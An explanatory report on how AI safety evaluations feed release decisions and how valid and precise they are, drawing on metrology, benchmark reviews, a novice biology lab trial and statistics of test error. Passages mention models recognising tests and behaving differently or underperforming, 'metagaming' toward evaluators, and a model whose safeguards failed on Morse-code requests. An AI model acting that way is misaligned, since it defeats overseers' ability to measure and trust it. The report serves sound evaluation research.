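# Validity and independent calibration of AI safety evaluations used in release decisions

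## How a safety evaluation becomes a release decision

A safety evaluation tests an AI model's dangerous capabilities, its tendency to behave harmfully, or the strength of the safeguards around it. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and many have promised to add protections or withhold a model if it does too well on a test of, for example, biological-weapons knowledge. A rule or review of this kind is a release gate. It relies heavily on a score, which is produced by an instrument. The instrument consists of the tasks, the prompts, the software that runs the tasks and records the model's behavior (the harness), the settings, the grader and the method of combining results. Even a strict gate can let a dangerous model through if the instrument underestimates the danger.

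Release gates of this sort date from 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea that year, and the first company policy followed in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing their own policies. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published one. The scheme is appealing because nobody has to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. The company defines in advance what it would consider dangerous, keeps testing, and commits to act when the tests find it. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer expects severe risk unless it adds new protections. Californian law and the European Union's code of practice now call for something similar.

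Most of these thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. An evaluation usually produces a percentage, so someone has to decide before release what percentage counts as significant help.

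### One biological test, from threat to decision

Suppose a developer wants to test for the danger described in Anthropic's sentence. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the industry practice described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

A safety evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and how. Here the threat is a lone novice trying to grow a known pathogen. The biologists the developer consults judge that such people mostly fail in the lab, when a culture dies and they cannot tell why. If the biologists have picked the wrong obstacle, the test will miss the danger no matter how well the later steps are done. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats but could still help an attacker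 in ways that nobody tested. Attackers may also combine two models, each strong where the other is weak.

The threat model determines the construct, which is the property the evaluation should measure. Here, that is the ability to help a novice rescue a failed experiment. To represent this ability, the developer commissions 200 written troubleshooting questions, some with photographs. But answering an expert's well-posed question differs, perhaps greatly, from coaching a beginner who cannot describe what went wrong. The model's training data may also contain the questions or near copies of them, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

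The next step is elicitation, which uses prompts, tools, computing time and extra training to bring out what the model can do. A safety-trained model will refuse many of the 200 questions, and a careless evaluator would count the refusals as ignorance, so developers keep versions with reduced refusals for testing only. The Forum judges elicitation effort against what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Because outsiders keep finding better techniques after a release, it suggests allowing a margin for later improvements or giving the result an expiry date. Some developers are also exploring tests on a snapshot from late in training instead of the finished model, but the Forum considers the methods for applying those results to the finished model not yet reliable.

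During the run, the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A crashed tool or a time limit that cuts an answer short looks the same as a wrong answer. A grader, which may be a biologist or another language model, then marks the free-text answers against a key, and a more lenient grader produces a higher overall score.

Suppose the model answers 104 of the 200 questions correctly, or 52 per cent. This average can hide a higher score on the questions that matter most. If 60 of the questions concern the one stage at which novices usually fail, and the model correctly answers 48 of those and 56 of the other 140, it scores 80 per cent on that stage and 40 per cent on the rest.

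Developers often use the performance of human experts as the threshold. They reason that a novice has not got past the obstacle if the AI's help falls well short of expert level, which assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near that level. If experts score 60 per cent on the same questions, the model is below the threshold. But the experts' score depends on who they were, how long they had, whether they could look things up and whether anyone paid them to try. Experts with a web browser and an afternoon to work might have scored 70, which would make the model look comfortably safe, while hurried experts might have scored 50, which would put the same model over the threshold.

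People make the decision by weighing the score alongside other evidence. A model that scores just below the threshold may go on to harder tests or get precautionary safeguards. The Forum notes that developers may err towards testing too many models further, since missing a danger is worse than running an extra test. The verdict can also be qualitative. For example, OpenAI judged versions of its research agent, deep research, without their protections to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

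The Forum calls a test like this one a bottleneck assessment. For a model well behind the leading ones, evaluators can take the less demanding route of showing that it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe. A more demanding option is a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless imitation of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare success rates.

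Weak elicitation, refusals and crashes lower the score, while leaked questions and a lenient grader raise it. These errors may not cancel out, and the ones that lower the score are more dangerous in a release decision.

### What a pass means

The biological test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as whether it deceives its user or works around its overseers. Safeguard evaluations test whether the protections hold under attack. A good result supports a different conclusion for each type, and none justifies saying simply that the model is safe.

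A model passes a capability evaluation by scoring below a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better method might have succeeded where the test failed. Their best evidence comes from a cyber security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. When another team changed the scaffolding, the tools and software around the model, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

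Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no amount of testing of the present kind can set an upper limit on capability. For misuse, though, they accept that evaluators need only find more of what the model can do than any attacker will. A pass on the biological test then means that people who tried at least as hard as the expected attackers, with tools at least as good, could not get expert-level help out of the model. That result no longer holds if attackers acquire better tools or a copy of the model itself. The lower bound also needs a qualification, because 104 right answers prove that the model can answer those questions, but it is unclear, as they accept, how far that ability carries over to a real laboratory.

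Propensity evaluations can miss rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of trials would still behave well in 300 out of 300 about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 95 per cent confidence, 300 trials without misbehaviour therefore exclude only rates above about 1 per cent, and a million similar conversations after release could still contain up to ten thousand failures. This bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model cannot tell the two apart. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such tests can expose a badly behaved model but can never give robust evidence that a model is well behaved, because a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

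A pass on a safeguard evaluation means that one team failed to get past the safeguards with the methods and time it had, and another team may think of a different method. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, mentions a system that was found only after its release to consistently give bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code. The document, which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

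A test of a model's safeguards can easily be mistaken for a test of its knowledge. If the developer had put its 200 questions to the ordinary version of the model, which refuses harmful requests, the low score would have been only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because nobody was trying to get around them. If the developer then treated that score as proof that the model lacks the knowledge, the release decision would lose its basis as soon as a prompt got past the refusals.

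### The gas detector

Metrology, the science of measurement, has names for these faults. The terms are easiest to learn with a simple instrument, such as the portable gas detector a worker carries when about to climb into a tank. The detector displays the level of an invisible gas as a number and sounds an alarm above a set level, and people use the result to decide whether to go in.

OSHA's *Calibrating and Testing Direct-Reading Monitors* (2024), guidance from the American workplace-safety agency, explains how to check a gas detector. The operator sets the sensor's zero, using air free of the target gas if necessary, and then exposes it to gas of known concentration from a cylinder. If the cylinder holds carbon monoxide at 100 parts per million (ppm) and five readings come out at 108, 109, 110, 111 and 112, their average is 110. NPL India, a national metrology laboratory, defines bias as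 the average of repeated readings minus the reference value, so this detector has a bias of +10 ppm. The scatter around 110 is random error. Averaging more readings reduces the random error but not the bias. Reliability is the degree to which repeated readings agree, so this detector is quite reliable even though it reads about 10 ppm too high.

Calibrating a gas detector means comparing its reading with a known concentration of gas to find the error. In a full calibration, the technician also corrects the reading. OSHA distinguishes calibration from a bump test, in which a puff of gas strong enough to set off the alarm confirms that the alarm works but doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. An AI developer could do the equivalent of a bump test by running its test of biological knowledge on a model that plainly has that knowledge, to see whether the score goes up at all.

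The detector can be no more accurate than the gas used to calibrate it, so someone has to vouch for the gas's stated concentration. A result is traceable if people can follow it back to an accepted reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", according to the definition adopted by NIST, the American standards institute. Each calibration in the chain adds to the measurement uncertainty, which is the stated range within which the true value plausibly lies after accounting for all known sources of error.

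Sensor readings also drift over time because of chemical wear, knocks, heat and damp. According to OSHA, this happens to every sensor, which is why operators should check a detector daily. An evaluation drifts when its results change even though the model being tested has not. A new version of the language model that does the grading is enough to cause this.

Gas detectors can respond to gases they were not built for. *Cross-sensitivities of electrochemical detectors used to monitor worker exposures to airborne contaminants* (Austin, Roberge and Goyer, 2005) describes tests in which 25 detectors were calibrated, zeroed and then exposed to other substances with none of the target gas present. In ethanol vapour at 1,000 ppm, five models of carbon monoxide detector read 11, 50, 66, 150 and 283 ppm. Four of those readings were above the carbon monoxide exposure limit of 35 ppm. Hydrogen sulphide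 had the opposite effect on one nitrogen dioxide detector, lowering its reading to almost −10 ppm. This could presumably hide real nitrogen dioxide, though the study did not test the two gases together. Toluene alone had no effect on any detector. Some of the responses were missing from the manufacturers' documentation, and calibrating with carbon monoxide would never have revealed the response to ethanol.

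This is cross-sensitivity, when a reading responds to something other than its target. AI evaluations have it too. Song and colleagues point out that different tests of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experimental design.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a measurement. An accurate carbon monoxide reading of 5 ppm supports the conclusion that a tank holds little of that gas, but not that the tank is safe, because the air may contain hydrogen sulphide or too little oxygen. Similarly, a biology score can accurately measure a model's quiz performance without showing whether the model would help novices work with pathogens.

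### Where the comparison fails

AI evaluations are not yet as mature a measuring tool as gas detectors. Song and colleagues observe that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk assessment, and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. In their judgement, benchmarks and audits often have weak validity because they pick up test-taking artefacts, generalise poorly to real use, and measure abstract concepts such as deception badly. This is an expert consensus from April 2025, not a count of measured errors, but there are two reasons to expect such weaknesses.

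Safety evaluations lack an agreed unit. JCGM (2012), the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, defines a unit as a quantity, adopted by convention, against which any other quantity of the same kind can be expressed as a ratio. Forty ppm is twice 20 ppm, but nobody can say that a model scoring 52 per cent on the biological test is twice as dangerous as one scoring 26, since a harder set of questions would change both scores and the ratio between them. Test scores are more like Rockwell hardness, which JCGM classes as an ordinal quantity because it puts materials in order and has only empirical links to other quantities. Engineers still specify steel by Rockwell hardness because laboratories follow the same procedure. A draft of the vocabulary's next edition, JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), also includes properties that are not quantities, on the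 view that transparent processes and reliable results are what make something metrology. The missing unit therefore need not rule out sound measurement, but evaluation also lacks a common procedure. The Forum reports that developers implement and score the same benchmarks inconsistently.

The other reason, which is harder to remedy, is that there is no natural reference value. The amount of gas in a tank is the same however it is measured, but a model's measured ability rises with the tools and effort that evaluators bring, and a model may underperform if it recognises the test. A small, old model that plainly cannot help anyone in a laboratory can serve as the zero point, as clean air does for a gas sensor. But no supplier can provide the equivalent of a certified gas cylinder, a model known to let a given share of novices make a pathogen, because nobody can run the experiment needed to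 establish that. Threat simulations come nearest, and the Forum suggests using them to decide which scores on the cheaper tests should cause concern. However, a simulation has its own threat model, tasks and graders, so calibrating against it still means relying on another evaluation.

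## Whether the test measures the danger it stands for

The model in the biological example answered 52 per cent of the questions, and its developer would like to conclude that it could not help a novice much in the laboratory. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, treat validity as the strength of the argument from a score to a claim. Several professional bodies for educational and psychological testing share this view, under which no test is valid or invalid in itself. For example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert. A developer whose test is too narrow for the claim it wants to make can therefore keep the test and make a more limited claim.

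The further a claim is from what the evaluators measured, the more evidence it needs. In the biological example, the final claim is four inferences away from the model's 104 right answers. The inferences are that the model falls short of experts on questions like these, that it therefore lacks an expert's ability to diagnose failed experiments, that a novice relying on it would therefore stay stuck, and that releasing it therefore adds little risk. The score nearly establishes the first inference but bears only indirectly on the last two. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends that readers of safety evaluations ask what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports.

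### Five kinds of evidence

Psychologists sort the evidence for such an argument into types, and Salaudeen and colleagues apply these types to AI. Content validity is the degree to which the questions cover everything that matters to the claim. For the biological test, the developer would need a list of the steps an attacker must complete, preferably drawn up by people who did not write the questions. The list would need to show which step each question tests and which steps no question covers. Tests built from convenient material often lack this coverage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

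Criterion validity is the extent to which a test's results agree with an accepted standard outside the test. The standard may be another assessment made under the same conditions or a later outcome. The ideal evidence for the biological test would be a series of laboratory trials, each with a different model, in which models with higher written scores helped novices more.

A criterion is easier to find for propensity tests, because the developer can observe what the model does after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, acting on a guess about what the evaluator wants) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test ranked the models usefully even though it gave the wrong rate of bad behaviour. A useful ranking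 is enough for choosing between two models, but a release gate with a fixed limit also needs an accurate rate.

Convergent validity is agreement between different tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity is the absence of such agreement with tests of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both to groups of benchmarks. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate to some degree. The simplest model treats each standardised score as one shared hidden ability times a multiplier, plus an error specific to that test. When the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their multipliers, so multipliers of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. Suppose two biology tests correlate at 0.72 across a few dozen models, but each also correlates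 at 0.7 with a history quiz. The biology tests agree with each other, but they may both be measuring little more than general competence.

External validity is whether a result holds in other settings. To test it here, the developer could have beginners describe their failed experiments in their own words, with their own bad photographs, and ask follow-up questions. If the model does much worse than it did on the experts' wording, the original score overstated how useful it is to a beginner. The model could also do better, because in a conversation the beginners can answer its questions about what went wrong.

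### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 specialists read the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models. They found that 78.2 per cent of these papers defined what was being measured, but judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

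The reviewers found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4 per cent of the papers, but that figure includes cases in which a benchmark's makers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2 per cent of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coded 46 of the papers and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the benchmarks were unrelated to safety.

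*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81 per cent) covered only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of adversarial prompts. In 143 (68 per cent), the model gave one answer to one message. Binary outcomes were the main or only measure in 166 (79 per cent), so a rude joke and a working recipe for a poison could count the same. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Only 79 (38 per cent) grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative because they coded the papers by hand.

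Their main criticism is that safety benchmarks measure a proxy through another proxy. Designers first replace an abstract harm with scenarios or prompts, then replace the model's behaviour in those scenarios with a number. If a developer lowers a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users encounter half as much harm, because nobody has checked the scale against harm. The biological test adds another stage, with rescuing a failed culture standing in for growing a pathogen, a written answer for the rescue, and a grader's mark for the answer. If neighbouring stages correlate at 0.8 and nothing else connects them, the mark correlates with the danger at only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

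Both reviews cover published benchmarks, whereas the tests used in release decisions are often private. A developer that builds a test from a careful threat model may do better than these averages, but an outsider cannot assume so without seeing the evidence.

### A laboratory trial as the criterion

One large experiment in biology has tested whether good written answers from AI models translate into success in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that laboratories employ to carry genes into cells.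 Staff gave them goals, an equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they did not need, but no protocols.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was success in all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

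Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, although 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group (P = 0.059).

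Other results lean towards a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step. They also analysed all five tasks together and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5 per cent. This estimate deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

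So few people finished that the trial could have missed effects that would matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but only 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise completion to about 12 per cent. It had roughly a three in four chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 17 per cent.

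The trial does provide evidence against large effects. Four of the 77 novices in the model group succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a true completion rate above about 13 per cent (the upper end of an exact 95 per cent interval). For these novices, models and conditions, the trial therefore excludes both the 40 per cent its designers allowed for and the 27 per cent that a panel of specialists and forecasters predicted. The ratio between the groups is less certain than the model group's rate, because the internet group's true rate may be lower than 6.6 per cent. A developer could cite the trial as evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but not as evidence that they made no difference. The wording of the policies leaves open whether doubling a small chance counts as "significant" help.

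### Why the written tests pointed the other way

Written tests of models from the same period suggested a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The study was small, with ten people on the written questions and 47 on the programming tasks, but its lowest plausible effect is about equal to the highest plausible effect per task in the laboratory.

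The two multiples are not quite comparable. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so no amount of help could have multiplied success at that task by more than 1.8. Success rates for cloning and virus production were low enough to rise fourfold, but they did not.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark questions come from experts, who know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded an image. But heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, so participants' reluctance to use the models cannot fully explain the result.

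Another explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They concluded that frequent bad advice was a barrier, as was a lack of tacit knowledge. They report that advice has since become more accurate, and that a 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had chosen the wrong ones.

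How long the trial's result will last depends on why the novices failed. A better-informed chatbot would change little if they lacked hand skills, but would help if the problem was bad advice, and the models in the trial were already more than a year old when Rodriguez and colleagues published. The cell-culture figures are evidence against relying on a lack of hand skills as a barrier. The trial's planners had expected that task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the people without AI managed it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio builds written virology tests, so it has some stake in the question, but the trial's data support it on this point.

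The same figures raise a concern about content validity. The developer in the biological example built its test around dying cultures because its biologists expected novices to fail there. In the trial, novices failed far more often at cloning and virus production, so most questions in a test based on the biologists' guess would have covered the wrong stage.

Developers have newer evidence of a different kind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in November 2026. In an exercise involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but none of the resulting reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' statements are a poor substitute for a control group, because in the laboratory trial people without AI grew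 more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it grew less convinced that it did. The blogger agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed that decision.

### Refusal rate

In many tests of safeguards and behaviour, an evaluator sends the model a list of harmful requests and reports the share it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) proposes measuring instead whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. (Anthropic uses "safety eval" only for tests of this kind, not for capability tests.) A refusal rate can be completely unrelated to the likelihood and severity of harm.

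Anthropic's example is a conversation about suicide or self-harm. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect refusal score but offers no support and directs nobody to human help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company counts turning away a person in crisis as a failure in its own right. In this case a higher score can accompany more harm, and a developer that trained its model to raise the score would make the model worse. Salaudeen and colleagues treat the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, and this would be one such consequence.

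Biology and cyber security are weaker examples than self-harm, where the refusal itself does the harm. Anthropic argues that a flat refusal is rarely the right response in these fields either, because a good model helps with legitimate work and withholds the operational details that would enable an attack. It recommends measuring compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones together. Suppose one model refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests and 60 out of 100 harmless ones, while another refuses 95 and 2. The first scores better on refusal rate alone. Someone concerned only with a pathogen might still prefer it, since turning away a student does little harm compared with helping someone make a weapon. Refusal rate is close to the right measure for a narrow list of requests that cannot be answered safely.

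Counting refusals in single exchanges can also miss harmful requests spread across a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner, using a series of questions that each look innocent. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. Even without a deceptive user, the pass rate for whole conversations can be much lower than for single messages. A model that handles each message well 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets through a ten-message conversation without a fault only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

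Yu and colleagues object that a refusal rate ignores how often people make the requests. They multiply the share of requests a model answers by the share of real conversations in which such requests occur. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm requests, which made up about 5 in 10,000 conversations, and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which made up 593 in 10,000. The products are about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 110. The two refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, while the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about 800. (These products follow from the formula and the inputs. The results that Yu and colleagues print for sexual and violent content do not, and may have changed places.)

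The correction helps with common harms, but it still counts any answer as a failure, even a kind and sensible reply to someone in distress. It also works poorly for rare catastrophes, because requests for help with a pathogen may be only one in ten million requests and still matter more than everything else on the list.

### Ruling danger out with an easier test

Defenders of proxies can accept most of this and still argue that the biological test need not resemble the real task, as long as it is easier. If nobody can help a novice make a pathogen without being able to answer the test's questions, then a model that cannot answer them cannot help. The logic is sound, but it applies only to low scores, which rule out danger. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, just as passing a written driving test does not show that someone can drive.

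A poor test result makes it less likely that a model is dangerous, but how much less depends almost entirely on how rarely dangerous models do badly on the test. Suppose a developer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that its model is dangerous, and that 99 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones would reach the experts' mark. If the model falls short, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.4 per cent (0.002 ÷ 0.562). If only 80 per cent of dangerous models would reach the mark, a model that falls short still has a 6.7 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.04 ÷ 0.60).

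A model that fails a written test may still be dangerous. The test may be harder than the real task in ways unrelated to danger. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which a model that knows the biology can fail to produce. The attacker may also supply what the model lacks, or take a route that avoids the tested step. The real task may not even require the tested ability. Zhang and colleagues' novices were about a quarter as accurate without AI as with it, yet five people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks using only the internet. These were different people facing different problems, so the comparison only suggests that someone can complete the laboratory work without the knowledge tested in the written questions.

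The trial can serve as an easier stand-in for the real task. Hong and colleagues did not require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, simplified some procedures, and let participants work on the tasks separately. A novice who fails under those conditions would presumably fail to make a weapon. But participants had only eight weeks, received four hours of training in using AI, and could not study at home or ask another person for help. A determined attacker would face none of those limits, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

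Even when test scores are soundly linked to danger, the test can't separate dangerous models from harmless ones once nearly every model does well. In the example above, suppose 99 per cent of the harmless models also reach the experts' mark. A model that reaches it then has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test, and hardly any model falls short. This is saturation, and for a release gate it sets in well before scores approach 100 per cent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 troubleshooting questions, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61. The test can still show which of two models knows more virology, but it can no longer show that either falls short of an expert. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards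 as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons.

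## Random error and grader error

The developer in the biological example took 52 per cent as the model's score and compared it with the experts' 60 per cent. Another 200 questions on the same subject would have given a different figure, and so would the same questions asked again the next day or marked by another grader. A developer with the right data can calculate how large these differences are likely to be.

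### How precise is 52 per cent?

Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0. If the model answers a randomly chosen question correctly with probability p, the mean score for a single answer is p. The score is 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add, so the total score for n answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For 104 right answers out of 200, the observed rate is 52 per cent and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. About 95 per cent of observed rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate,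 so the 95 per cent interval runs from 45 to 59 per cent.

The experts' score of 60 is just above that interval, but it has random error too. If it also comes from one answer to each of 200 questions, the 8-point gap has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The interval for the gap then runs from −2 to 18, so the model may be as good as the experts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the institute's statistical guidance for AI evaluation, calls performance on that population generalized accuracy and performance on the exact questions asked benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates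 of generalized accuracy must account for chance in which questions the test contains. A release decision nearly always needs generalized accuracy, since attackers will not limit themselves to the developer's test questions.

### More questions or more runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Each question therefore has its own long-run success rate. These rates vary between questions with variance σ²_task, and individual answers scatter around them with average variance σ²_run. Averaging k answers to each question divides the run variance by k, and averaging over n questions divides everything by n. The variance of the final score is

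σ²_task/n + σ²_run/(nk)

Raising k shrinks only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes σ²_task 1/12 and σ²_run 1/6. A test like the biological one would then have these standard errors:

| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
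| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

Asking 2,000 questions once each gives the developer half the error of asking 200 questions ten times each, though both produce 2,000 answers. Repeating the 200 questions more times cannot bring the error below 2.0 points, because repeats give no information about the questions left out. A developer that ran the 200 questions ten times and treated the 2,000 answers as independent would report an error of 1.1 points, half the true figure.

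Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run variance, as some evaluators do. A lower temperature makes a model favour its most likely words. On a true-or-false test with evenly spread success rates, a model at zero temperature always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the run variance but triples the task variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run before the change. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Task variance made up most of the total at a temperature of 0.2 and run variance did at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

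The split between the two variances can also matter for safety. A model that gives a usable answer to the same fifth of dangerous questions every time scores 20 per cent, and so does a model that gives one to every dangerous question a fifth of the time. An attacker who asks each question ten times will get a usable answer to about 89 per cent of them from the second model (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but still only 20 per cent from the first.

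*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST guidance, recommends considering generalized linear mixed models to separate the variances. These regressions estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals than simple averages give, though the regressions require extra assumptions. On two sets of reasoning tasks where the models averaged roughly 83 per cent, the regressions showed that the models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than those about logic. An evaluator with one system and only a few runs can use a beta-binomial model, which treats the questions' success rates as draws from a common distribution. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends that approach to uses such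 as analysing a system's sensitivity.

### Related questions

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the developer wrote its 200 questions about 40 failed experiments, five questions each. A model that misunderstands an experiment will probably get several of its five questions wrong. For groups of m questions whose scores correlate at ρ, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the 200 questions give about as much precision as 67 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.5 to 6.1 points, and the interval widens to 40–64, which includes the experts' score of 60.

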